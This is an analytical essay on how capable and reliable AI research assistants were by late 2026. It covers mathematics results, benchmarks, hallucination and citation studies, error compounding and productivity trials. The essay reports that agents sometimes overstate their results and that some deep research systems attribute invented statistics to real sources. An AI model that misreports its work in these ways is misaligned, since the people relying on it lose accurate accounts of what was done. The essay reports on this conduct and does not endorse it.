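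When the test appeared in 2025, GPT-5 with coding tools solved only around 10 per cent of the problems. By October 2026, seven leading models had each solved the same 30 of the revised version's 70 problems on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis dropped those as too easy and kept the other 40. GPT-6 Astra solved 72 per cent of the remaining problems. If it could also solve the 30 that were dropped, it would score about 84 per cent on the full set.

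However, the quality of reasoning a user gets depends on the effort setting. On the company's overall index, which combines nine tests, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting, which cost about $10 per task, and 35 at its lowest, which cost about $1.

Even so, today's best models plausibly meet the standard for closed questions in science. The right specialist will answer some questions better, but no specialist covers more than a small part of HLE, and a physicist with a question about tendons may not know which specialist to ask.

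### Problems that nobody has solved

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with unit sides give four such pairs, while two equilateral triangles with unit sides, joined along an edge, give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

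One success reveals little about how often a model succeeds, and OpenAI's next batch of results revealed little about it either. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presented new results on ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra. One improved a limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space that had stood since 1978, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026). OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. But the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

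OpenAI supplied that number with its next release. On 6 October it posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) notes that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model had mostly proved general statements, not just searched for a lucky exception.

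These figures give rough odds for someone with one question. The model made some progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried, or about one in 11. If it fully solved 63 per cent of those 372, that would be about 234 full solutions, or one in 17 of all the problems it tried. At that rate, someone with ten similar problems would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting at least one full solution, if success on each were independent of the others.

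| Outcome | Approximate number of problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full solution | 234 | 6% |
| Solution of special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 38 | 1% |
| No published result | 3,628 | 91% |

Fully solving one in 17 major open problems is an extraordinary success rate. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost about the same, OpenAI spent $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. A university could easily spend more than that on a few months of a doctoral student's time.

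A model's success rate on ordinary questions could be quite different. Most mathematicians spend their days on smaller problems than these, such as a lemma they need for a paper, and a model should solve more of those. But all 4,000 problems came with a clear statement of what to prove, and arriving at such a statement is often a large part of the work. The success rate also depends on which problems are chosen and how much effort is spent on them. Leech and colleagues contrast October's rate with a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

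The output of the other 3,628 attempts also matters. If the model reported that it had not found a proof, each failure cost the user a little money and took a few hours. If it usually returned a plausible but wrong proof, a user would have to pick out one sound proof among about 17, which might take longer than solving an easier problem by hand.

Mathematicians increasingly avoid this problem by using Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. About 45 per cent of the October papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person then has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. This can save a lot of work, as with one 199-page October paper whose formal statement is nine lines long.

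That paper is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the others.

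The papers without Lean code need more traditional checking. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. They consider this normal for research mathematics. But a sign error can invalidate a whole argument, and a reader without the relevant training would probably miss it.

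Some of the proofs also depend on each other. One settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians answered the same question for whole numbers in 1970, but couldn't extend the method to fractions. The model's 62-page proof avoids the step that had stopped them, and relies on two other new results from the same release. Mathematicians normally build on other results in this way, but anyone checking the proof has to check those two as well.

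In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. These will help, because a proof is more useful to researchers who understand it, although others can still rely on its conclusion if it is correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them could do all sorts of new things.

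In mathematics, AI has clearly passed the standard for unsolved problems. There is less evidence from other fields, but it is growing. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, helped solve two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Most of biology and chemistry has no equivalent of Lean, and a laboratory may need months to test one proposed mechanism, so a success rate of one in 17 would be much less attractive there.

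### Rules that nobody has explained

A model can solve even an open problem in mathematics with methods it has read about thousands of times. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to remove that advantage. It consists of small, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. Scientists do something similar when they start using an unfamiliar instrument.

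The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up.

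The perfect score is easy to overinterpret. The 30-point difference between the two set-ups shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it, and a scientist who buys an assistant gets whichever software the company ships. But even the lower score rules out the idea that these models can only repeat patterns from their training data. Within eight months, they went from almost complete failure to beating most of the games.

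The games are still much tidier than a laboratory. Each has a definite way to win, and a player who presses the wrong button can see straight away that it did nothing useful. A scientist who gets a strange reading may not know for weeks whether it came from the sample, the instrument or a mistake in the analysis.

### Judgement with a delayed answer

Forecasting is one of the few fair tests of judgement. Nobody knows the answer when the forecaster gives a probability, so a model can't have memorised it, but events later settle the question. A good forecaster has to weigh conflicting evidence, decide how much past cases matter and avoid being too sure.

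In a comparison run by the forecasting site Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from luck (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

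These results are impressive, and professional forecasters are a much tougher comparison than the average scientist. But a forecasting contest needs questions that events will settle clearly and fairly soon, so it can't test the choice between two ten-year research programmes. A model's success at forecasting a few months ahead is some reason to trust its advice on ten-year plans, but not a very strong one.

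Medical diagnosis tests a different part of judgement, choosing what to find out next. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

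The hard cases somewhat overstate the system's advantage, because the study compared it with generalists, who would normally call in a specialist for such patients. The emergency cases are therefore more informative, and the system still led by 33 points on those. Simulation removes some of the difficulty for both the system and the generalists, since neither has to notice that a patient looks frightened or is leaving something out.

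Choosing the next medical test is like choosing the next experiment, because both involve looking for the observation that would best distinguish between several possible explanations. But someone had already diagnosed every case in the study. A scientist investigating a new disease may have to consider that none of the existing explanations is right.

### History, law and philosophy

The evidence is much thinner in subjects where experts can reasonably disagree about the same material. Models can answer factual questions about history, but two excellent historians may disagree about why the Roman Republic fell, and no later event will show which was right.

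Exam-makers understandably avoid such questions. Phan and colleagues excluded moral and open-ended questions from HLE, and only about 9 per cent of the exam covers the humanities and social sciences, compared with 41 per cent for mathematics. An overall score can therefore hide a serious weakness. A model that answered only 15 per cent of the humanities and social science questions correctly, but 80 per cent of the rest, would still score about 74 per cent, the same as Fable 5.2. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.2 is this uneven, but its overall score does not rule it out.

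In law, test-makers can assess more of a model's work by breaking good work into parts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test with 120 tasks in which a model must produce legal documents. Three judges mark each document against a list of criteria, and any serious hallucination reduces the score to zero. Judges can use such a list to check whether a memo covers the governing cases and reaches a conclusion that the authorities support. The list is less useful for deciding which of two lawful strategies a client should choose, or whether an unusual argument might persuade a court.

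For philosophy and the more interpretive parts of history, much of the evidence is still anecdotal. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to reconstruct "history's hardest humanities class" and to do original academic research. Mollick then called the model "jagged AGI", suggesting that it could do a lot, but unevenly. An experienced academic's impression is some evidence, but Mollick chose the tasks himself and there was no blind comparison with human work.

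This difficulty is especially serious in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some of this research is experimental, and a model can help with that as it would with any other programming. Other work is conceptual, such as asking what it would mean for an AI to be honest about something it has no words for, or whether a proposed safeguard would still work on a system clever enough to anticipate it. Such a system may not exist yet, so people have to judge the argument by reading it, and specialists often disagree about which arguments are good.

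An assistant could help with conceptual work without resolving the questions itself. It could find a counterexample, notice that an argument uses one word in two senses, or point out that someone has already made the same proposal. A person can check each of these fairly quickly. Advice about which question is worth asking, or whether a whole approach rests on a mistake, is much harder to check. A fluent assistant with poor judgement could do the most harm here, because a researcher might spend a year following its advice.

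Researchers could test this kind of judgement in several ways, all imperfect. Experts could compare arguments by people and machines without knowing which is which, although they might reward style. Researchers could plant a subtle mistake in a good argument and see whether a model finds it, but this tests criticism more than originality. They could also have a model rank old research proposals whose outcomes are now known, but a model trained on the later literature may have memorized which ones succeeded.

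### Is the ability even enough to call the assistant general?

A single model can discuss hummingbird anatomy, Roman politics and contract law, so today's assistants are general in the sense that they cover almost every subject. The more difficult question is whether they are good enough in almost every subject. The October results from Artificial Analysis suggest that their strength still varies a good deal with the type of work:

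| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research problems in physics | Correct answer | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many subjects | Correct answer | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific analysis on a computer | Work passes every automated test | 63% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | A project's maintainer would accept the change | 46% |
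| GDP.pdf | Tasks based on long professional documents | Answer meets every criterion | 33% |

The two lowest scores are on tests where success most resembles satisfying a demanding client. This fits the idea that models do best when there is a single answer to find. But the tests differ in difficulty, and their makers look for tasks that models still fail, so the scores can't be used to rank professions.

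Strict marking also explains part of the pattern. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. If a model met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, it would meet all of them on only about a third of the tasks. So a model that scores 33 per cent could still be getting most of the details right. Work that is 92 per cent right can be very useful, but somebody still has to find the 8 per cent that is wrong.

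The best model also depends on the task. Six models led at least one of the nine tests in the index, and Opus 5.5, the overall leader, came first on only three. Someone who wanted the strongest help in every field would have to switch between companies' products.

The best evidence comes from fields where answers are easy to check, plausibly for two reasons. Developers can train models more effectively in those fields, as Narayanan's argument about verifiers implies, and test-makers can measure progress there, so people notice it. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the industry knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to design meaningful tests at the frontier. If so, the two reasons reinforce each other, because companies will tend to improve what they can already measure.

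If training is the main reason, assistants for philosophy and interpretive history really are behind those for mathematics, and might not become excellent until shortly before AGI. If measurement is the main reason, they may already be nearly as good, but nobody has shown it. The forecasting results somewhat favour measurement, since bots caught up with professionals on questions that had no answer at the time. But developers can train a bot on thousands of old forecasting questions whose outcomes are known, and they have no comparable answers for questions like why the Roman Republic fell.

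Both reasons probably apply. The assistant is already general enough to help a scientist who needs a competent answer in an unfamiliar subject. That doesn't establish whether a historian or an alignment theorist can rely on its judgement about what to work on. For now, their best available test is to try it on questions they have already spent years thinking about.

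## How reliable must it be?

How reliable an assistant must be depends on the task. A scientist who asks an assistant about her own field will find that some of its answers are wrong, but she can tolerate many errors if she can spot them quickly and missing one does little harm. The same error rate would be intolerable if checking the answers took longer than doing the work herself.

### When asking saves time

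Suppose a task would take her *T* minutes to do alone. Asking the assistant takes *a* minutes and checking its answer takes *C*. The answer has a probability *e* of being wrong. She misses a share *m* of the wrong answers, and each one she misses costs her *L* minutes later on. When she catches an error, she does the task herself. Her expected time is

*a* + *C* + *e*(1 − *m*)*T* + *emL*

and the assistant saves time if this comes to less than *T*.

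Suppose a researcher has a task that would take her two hours (*T* = 120), and that she needs five minutes to ask the assistant and 30 to check its answer. The assistant is wrong one time in five, and she misses a quarter of its errors (*e* = 0.2, *m* = 0.25). Asking and checking take 35 minutes, and redoing the work after caught errors adds an average of 0.2 × 0.75 × 120 = 18. If each missed error loses her ten hours (*L* = 600), missed errors add another 0.2 × 0.25 × 600 = 30. The average total is 83 minutes, so she saves 37.

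Now suppose she builds an experiment on the answer, and a missed error loses her 30 hours (*L* = 1,800). Missed errors then add 90 minutes, bringing the total to 143 minutes, so she would do better to work alone. She breaks even when a missed error loses her 1,340 minutes, or a little over 22 hours.

The table shows how her expected time, in minutes, responds to other changes.

| What changes | *L* = 600 | *L* = 1,800 |
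|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 83 | 143 |
| The assistant makes half as many errors | 59 | 89 |
| Checking takes 10 minutes instead of 30 | 63 | 123 |
| She misses 5% of errors instead of 25% | 64 | 76 |
| She doesn't check at all | 125 | 365 |
| The assistant is never wrong, but she still checks for 30 minutes | 35 | 35 |
| Software checks the answer in one minute and misses nothing | 30 | 30 |

An assistant that is wrong one time in five, but whose work software can check in a minute, saves more time than a flawless assistant whose work takes half an hour to check. Machine-checked proofs come close to the first case. When missed errors do a lot of damage, a better check also helps more than a better assistant. At *L* = 1,800, catching 95 per cent of the errors cuts her time to 76 minutes, while halving the number of errors cuts it only to 89.

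If the check catches every error, the formula implies that the assistant saves time when its chance of being right is greater than (*a* + *C*)/*T*. It has to be right 29 per cent of the time if the check takes 30 minutes, but only 5 per cent if it takes one minute. In the original example, if a missed error would waste less than 320 minutes, she would save time on average by accepting every answer unread instead of checking it.

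The formula treats *m* as fixed, but people probably check less carefully as they come to trust a system. If the assistant made half as many errors but she missed twice the share of them, the same number would get through. Her expected time at *L* = 1,800 would fall from 143 minutes to only 131, rather than to the 89 expected with *m* fixed.

The formula also understates the assistant's value, because it assumes that the researcher never makes a mistake when she works alone. If an unnoticed error wastes 30 hours whether she or the assistant makes it, the assistant still saves time overall if she would get more than about 1.5 per cent of her tasks wrong on her own, as many scientists probably do.

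### Knowing when not to answer

A wrong answer does more damage than an admission of ignorance, which wastes only the time spent asking. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognize when they don't know an answer. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The answers are short and exact, such as a name or a date. Models must rely on memory, without search, and are told to answer only if they are confident.

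A separate model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *d* are the numbers of each, then

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *d*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *d*)

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers.

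When the test appeared in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so about half of all its responses were wrong. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model declining every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

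Scores have since risen a lot, even though the questions have become harder. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79 per cent correct and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means that about 12 per cent of its responses were wrong, which is over half of the 21 per cent it failed to get right.

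Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists Argon's hallucination rate as 4 per cent and its accuracy as about 48 per cent. At its high effort setting, Carbon, a stronger Gemini 4 model, got 58 per cent right and had a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50 per cent.

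| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Which of these is most useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If it subtracted three for each wrong answer, Fable would score 43 and Argon 42. If it subtracted ten, Fable would score −41 and Argon 28. In the two-hour task, a missed error cost five or 15 times as much as the whole task. For work like that, someone who can't easily check the answers might sensibly prefer Argon, even though it answers far fewer questions correctly.

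A more cautious model may get fewer answers right, because it gives up lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon got 50 per cent of the test's older questions right, five percentage points less than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious, since Carbon's hallucination rate was 4 per cent at medium effort, lower than at high effort.

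A low hallucination rate also doesn't make a model useful by itself. The third-lowest rate in the current version, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that nobody would choose as a research assistant.

Because the test bans search, it probably overstates how often a working assistant would get these facts wrong. But an assistant has to notice that it doesn't know something before it looks it up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even a model with modest knowledge could work well with search tools if it reliably recognises what it doesn't know. If a model declines half the questions in the test, an assistant with a search engine might look those up instead.

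### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. The errors begin when a model learns to predict text. Many facts follow a pattern, but the birthday of a little-known chemist doesn't. If the model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones and still has to complete the sentence, it will sometimes give a wrong date.

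Further training could teach the model to decline, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer instead lost *k* points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50 per cent for a one-point penalty and 90 per cent for a nine-point penalty.

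Kalai and colleagues therefore want test-makers to change how they score the benchmarks that already dominate the leaderboards. They think adding more specialised hallucination tests won't solve the problem, which seems right as long as companies advertise scores that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the scoring they want in its overall index, where avoiding hallucinations accounts for a third of AA-Omniscience's weight. But the same index includes HLE-Diamond, which gives no credit for declining to answer.

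Human ratings can also reward confidence, which encourages guessing. Partial credit may not remove that incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the example of WildBench, a test based on real conversations that offers partial credit. Its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" would score lower than a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination can never disappear, since any language model must disagree with the truth on some inputs. This matters less for a research assistant than it might appear, because the proof doesn't imply that the errors are common or fall on questions anyone would ask. A model can also avoid a false statement by declining to answer, and Gemini 4's results suggest that developers can get models to do this a good deal more often.

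But declining to answer is a crude way to express doubt. A well-calibrated assistant would attach a probability to each claim, and about 80 per cent of the claims it rated at 80 per cent would be true. The scientist could then spend her time checking the doubtful ones.

Good calibration saves the most time when missed errors do little damage. Suppose that the assistant in the two-hour example answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and marks 40 answers as doubtful, including 18 of the wrong ones. If she checks only those 40 instead of all 100, her expected time per question falls from 83 minutes to 72 when a missed error sets her back ten hours. When a missed error sets her back 30 hours, her expected time rises from 143 minutes to 150, because she misses the two wrong answers that the assistant didn't mark.

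The evidence on how well calibrated models are is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, whereas *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Both could be true, since it is much easier to put a probability on one of four options than on a paragraph about an unfamiliar experiment. The forecasting results are more encouraging, because a system with badly calibrated probabilities could hardly have matched professional forecasters. But those systems were judged on the probabilities they gave, and a chatbot usually doesn't give a probability when it answers a chemist's question.

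### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation should make an answer easier to check. Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports, supply dozens of them. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers examined how often the cited page supports the claim, using 130 research questions and 14 models. Software extracted each cited claim and opened the link. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

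The leading commercial models' links worked at least 94 per cent of the time, and more than 80 per cent of their citations led to relevant pages, but those pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. GPT-5.4's links worked 100.0 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of its claims had support. A reader who clicks a few links and glances at the headlines would miss almost all of the unsupported claims. In the formula, this quick check has a low *C* but an *m* close to 1.

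Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 77 per cent, but its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came second, with 69.

The team also varied how many times two of the models could use the search tools, from two to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79 per cent to 17 for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 for Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the drop came between two uses and ten. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models given more material mix up which fact came from which source. If so, a thorough search can make a report by models like these harder to trust.

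The study has several weaknesses, and some of them probably make the models look worse than they were:

- The judge was itself a language model, and the team reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions on factual support by hand.
- The judge of relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of factual support had the same limit, it would have rejected claims whose evidence came further down.
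- When a citation stood at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences that had none. Some of those may have been the model's own commentary.
- A claim failed if the page contradicted it, but also if the page didn't mention it or the judge was unsure. Many unsupported claims may well be true.
- The published success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model may have answered about 30 questions, not 130.

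Companies have also replaced most of these models since, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how reliable an assistant will be in December 2026. The gap between good links and poor support is harder to dismiss, because all the commercial models showed it.

A later study, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem when it tested three of the highest-ranked open-source deep research systems on 20 questions. Citations supported 58.7 per cent of the claims that needed them in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. This standard is stricter than Onweller and colleagues', because a claim that needs a citation and has none also counts as a failure. The judge was again a language model, and its detailed verdicts on individual steps agreed with human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 sentences.

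Hirsch and colleagues also distinguished badly cited claims from invented ones. About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were missing or incomplete citations, which a reader can repair with some effort. But 95 per cent of TrajectoryKit's errors were hallucinations, and it repeatedly attributed invented, precise statistics to real sources. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model than the other two systems used for their main agents, which probably explains much of the difference.

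Dead and invented links are the easiest part of the problem to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that between 5 and 18 per cent of the links from ten mostly 2025-era systems didn't work. Between 3 and 13 per cent were also missing from the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues then gave three models an 83-line link-checking program. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and the other two models also ended up below 1 per cent.

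Checking links this way takes little effort and works well, but a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. The checker also helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the checker and then kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

Fixing unsupported claims takes more work. Hirsch and colleagues tried telling AI-Q's main agent not to use uncited information and, separately, giving it extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. Each change raised the share of supported claims from about 65 to 70 per cent in a larger set of 50 questions. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so some or all of the gain could be due to chance.

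In the same study, only 3.8 per cent of AI-Q's extracts from single documents were faulty, compared with 70.8 per cent of the sampled sentences in the notes its research agents wrote from several documents. An assistant that showed the relevant extract beside each claim would therefore give the reader something fairly dependable to check against. She could compare two sentences in a few seconds instead of searching a 40-page paper, and would probably catch more errors.

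### Errors in long tasks

Small error rates are a serious problem when a task has many steps. If a task has 50 steps and each is right 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 0.36. Halving the error rate to 1 per cent raises this to 0.61. For a 90 per cent chance of no errors, each step has to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but in real work they rarely do. Errors can cluster in a few tasks. Suppose that a model misunderstands one task in 50, getting every step wrong, and does the other 49 perfectly. Each step is still right 98 per cent of the time on average, but the chance of a flawless task is 98 per cent instead of 36. But running a task again and comparing the results won't reveal a misunderstanding that every run shares.

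Agents can also correct themselves. When a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong and try again. If it fixed nine in ten of its errors, the effective error rate would fall from 2 per cent per step to 0.2, and the chance of finishing 50 steps without an uncorrected error would rise to about 90 per cent. Self-correction depends on feedback, so it should work much better for code than for a literature review, where an agent that misreads a paper gets no error message.

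Without such feedback, later steps can make an early mistake harder to notice. Hirsch and colleagues compare deep research systems to a game of telephone, because each agent summarises what the previous one passed on. In one example, the agent that searched the web invented a claim, and the later agents, though they did their own steps correctly, carried it into the final report.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies other errors that a final answer can hide. Agents sometimes rely on the short previews in search results without opening the page, or ignore evidence they have already found. When sources conflict, an agent may adopt the version it saw early on, and in a long task it can drift from the original question. A person who reads only the finished report would have trouble detecting any of these errors,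 and the agent's own account may not help, since agents sometimes overstate their results.

This is a strong reason to check the work along the way. Suppose each step of a 50-step task independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and a human checker catches every error. If she checks only at the end and restarts the task whenever she finds an error, the agent will need about 137 steps on average to produce a flawless result. If she checks after every ten steps and has the agent redo only the faulty block, it will need about 61.

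She has to check more often, which is worthwhile only if each check is fairly quick. But frequent checks also keep her from building on a mistake for days before she finds it. A system that would usually fail to complete 50 steps unattended can therefore already be a good assistant, as long as a person can tell at points along the way whether the work is sound.

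## Do researchers who use these systems get more done?

Most scientists who use AI probably get more done, but nobody has measured the gain well. The largest surveys rely on scientists' own estimates, and the best-known trials tested programmers. It is less clear that scientific fields make discoveries faster, because somebody still has to test the extra ideas.

### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week would finish the same work in about 38, and could get about 18 per cent more done if the spare hours were equally productive.

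The average saving for all scientists is probably less than seven hours. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that figure covers only scientists who reported a net saving, not those who broke even or lost time. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the study team recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the team also works for Google or Google DeepMind, which make the Gemini models.

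Nearly nine in ten of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking is left with a little over five.

A more serious weakness is that nobody timed the work. To report time saved, scientists had to guess how long their week's work would have taken without AI, and such guesses can be badly wrong.

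### Trials with programmers

The best-known evidence of such mistakes comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task.

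The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers believed that AI had cut the time by 20 per cent.

People who know a project this well are probably among the hardest to help, because they can often make a change faster than they can explain it to an assistant and check the result. The programmers also used the tools of February to June 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Their misjudgement is still a reason for caution about surveys, because they were wrong by 39 percentage points and seven hours is only 16 per cent of a 45-hour week.

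METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gave separate estimates for the two groups:

| Trial and participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, ten of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

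Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, though both intervals include a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

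METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. That seems right, since a trial that leaves out the 20-hour jobs will miss some of the biggest time savings. But reluctance to work without AI is by itself weak evidence that AI speeds up work, because the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

Surveys have the same problem. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. If a scientist makes ten charts in the time one used to take, but her paper needs only two, she hasn't done ten times as much useful work.

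Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. Both findings could be correct because the two groups did different work, but METR itself has doubts about the size of the reported gains.

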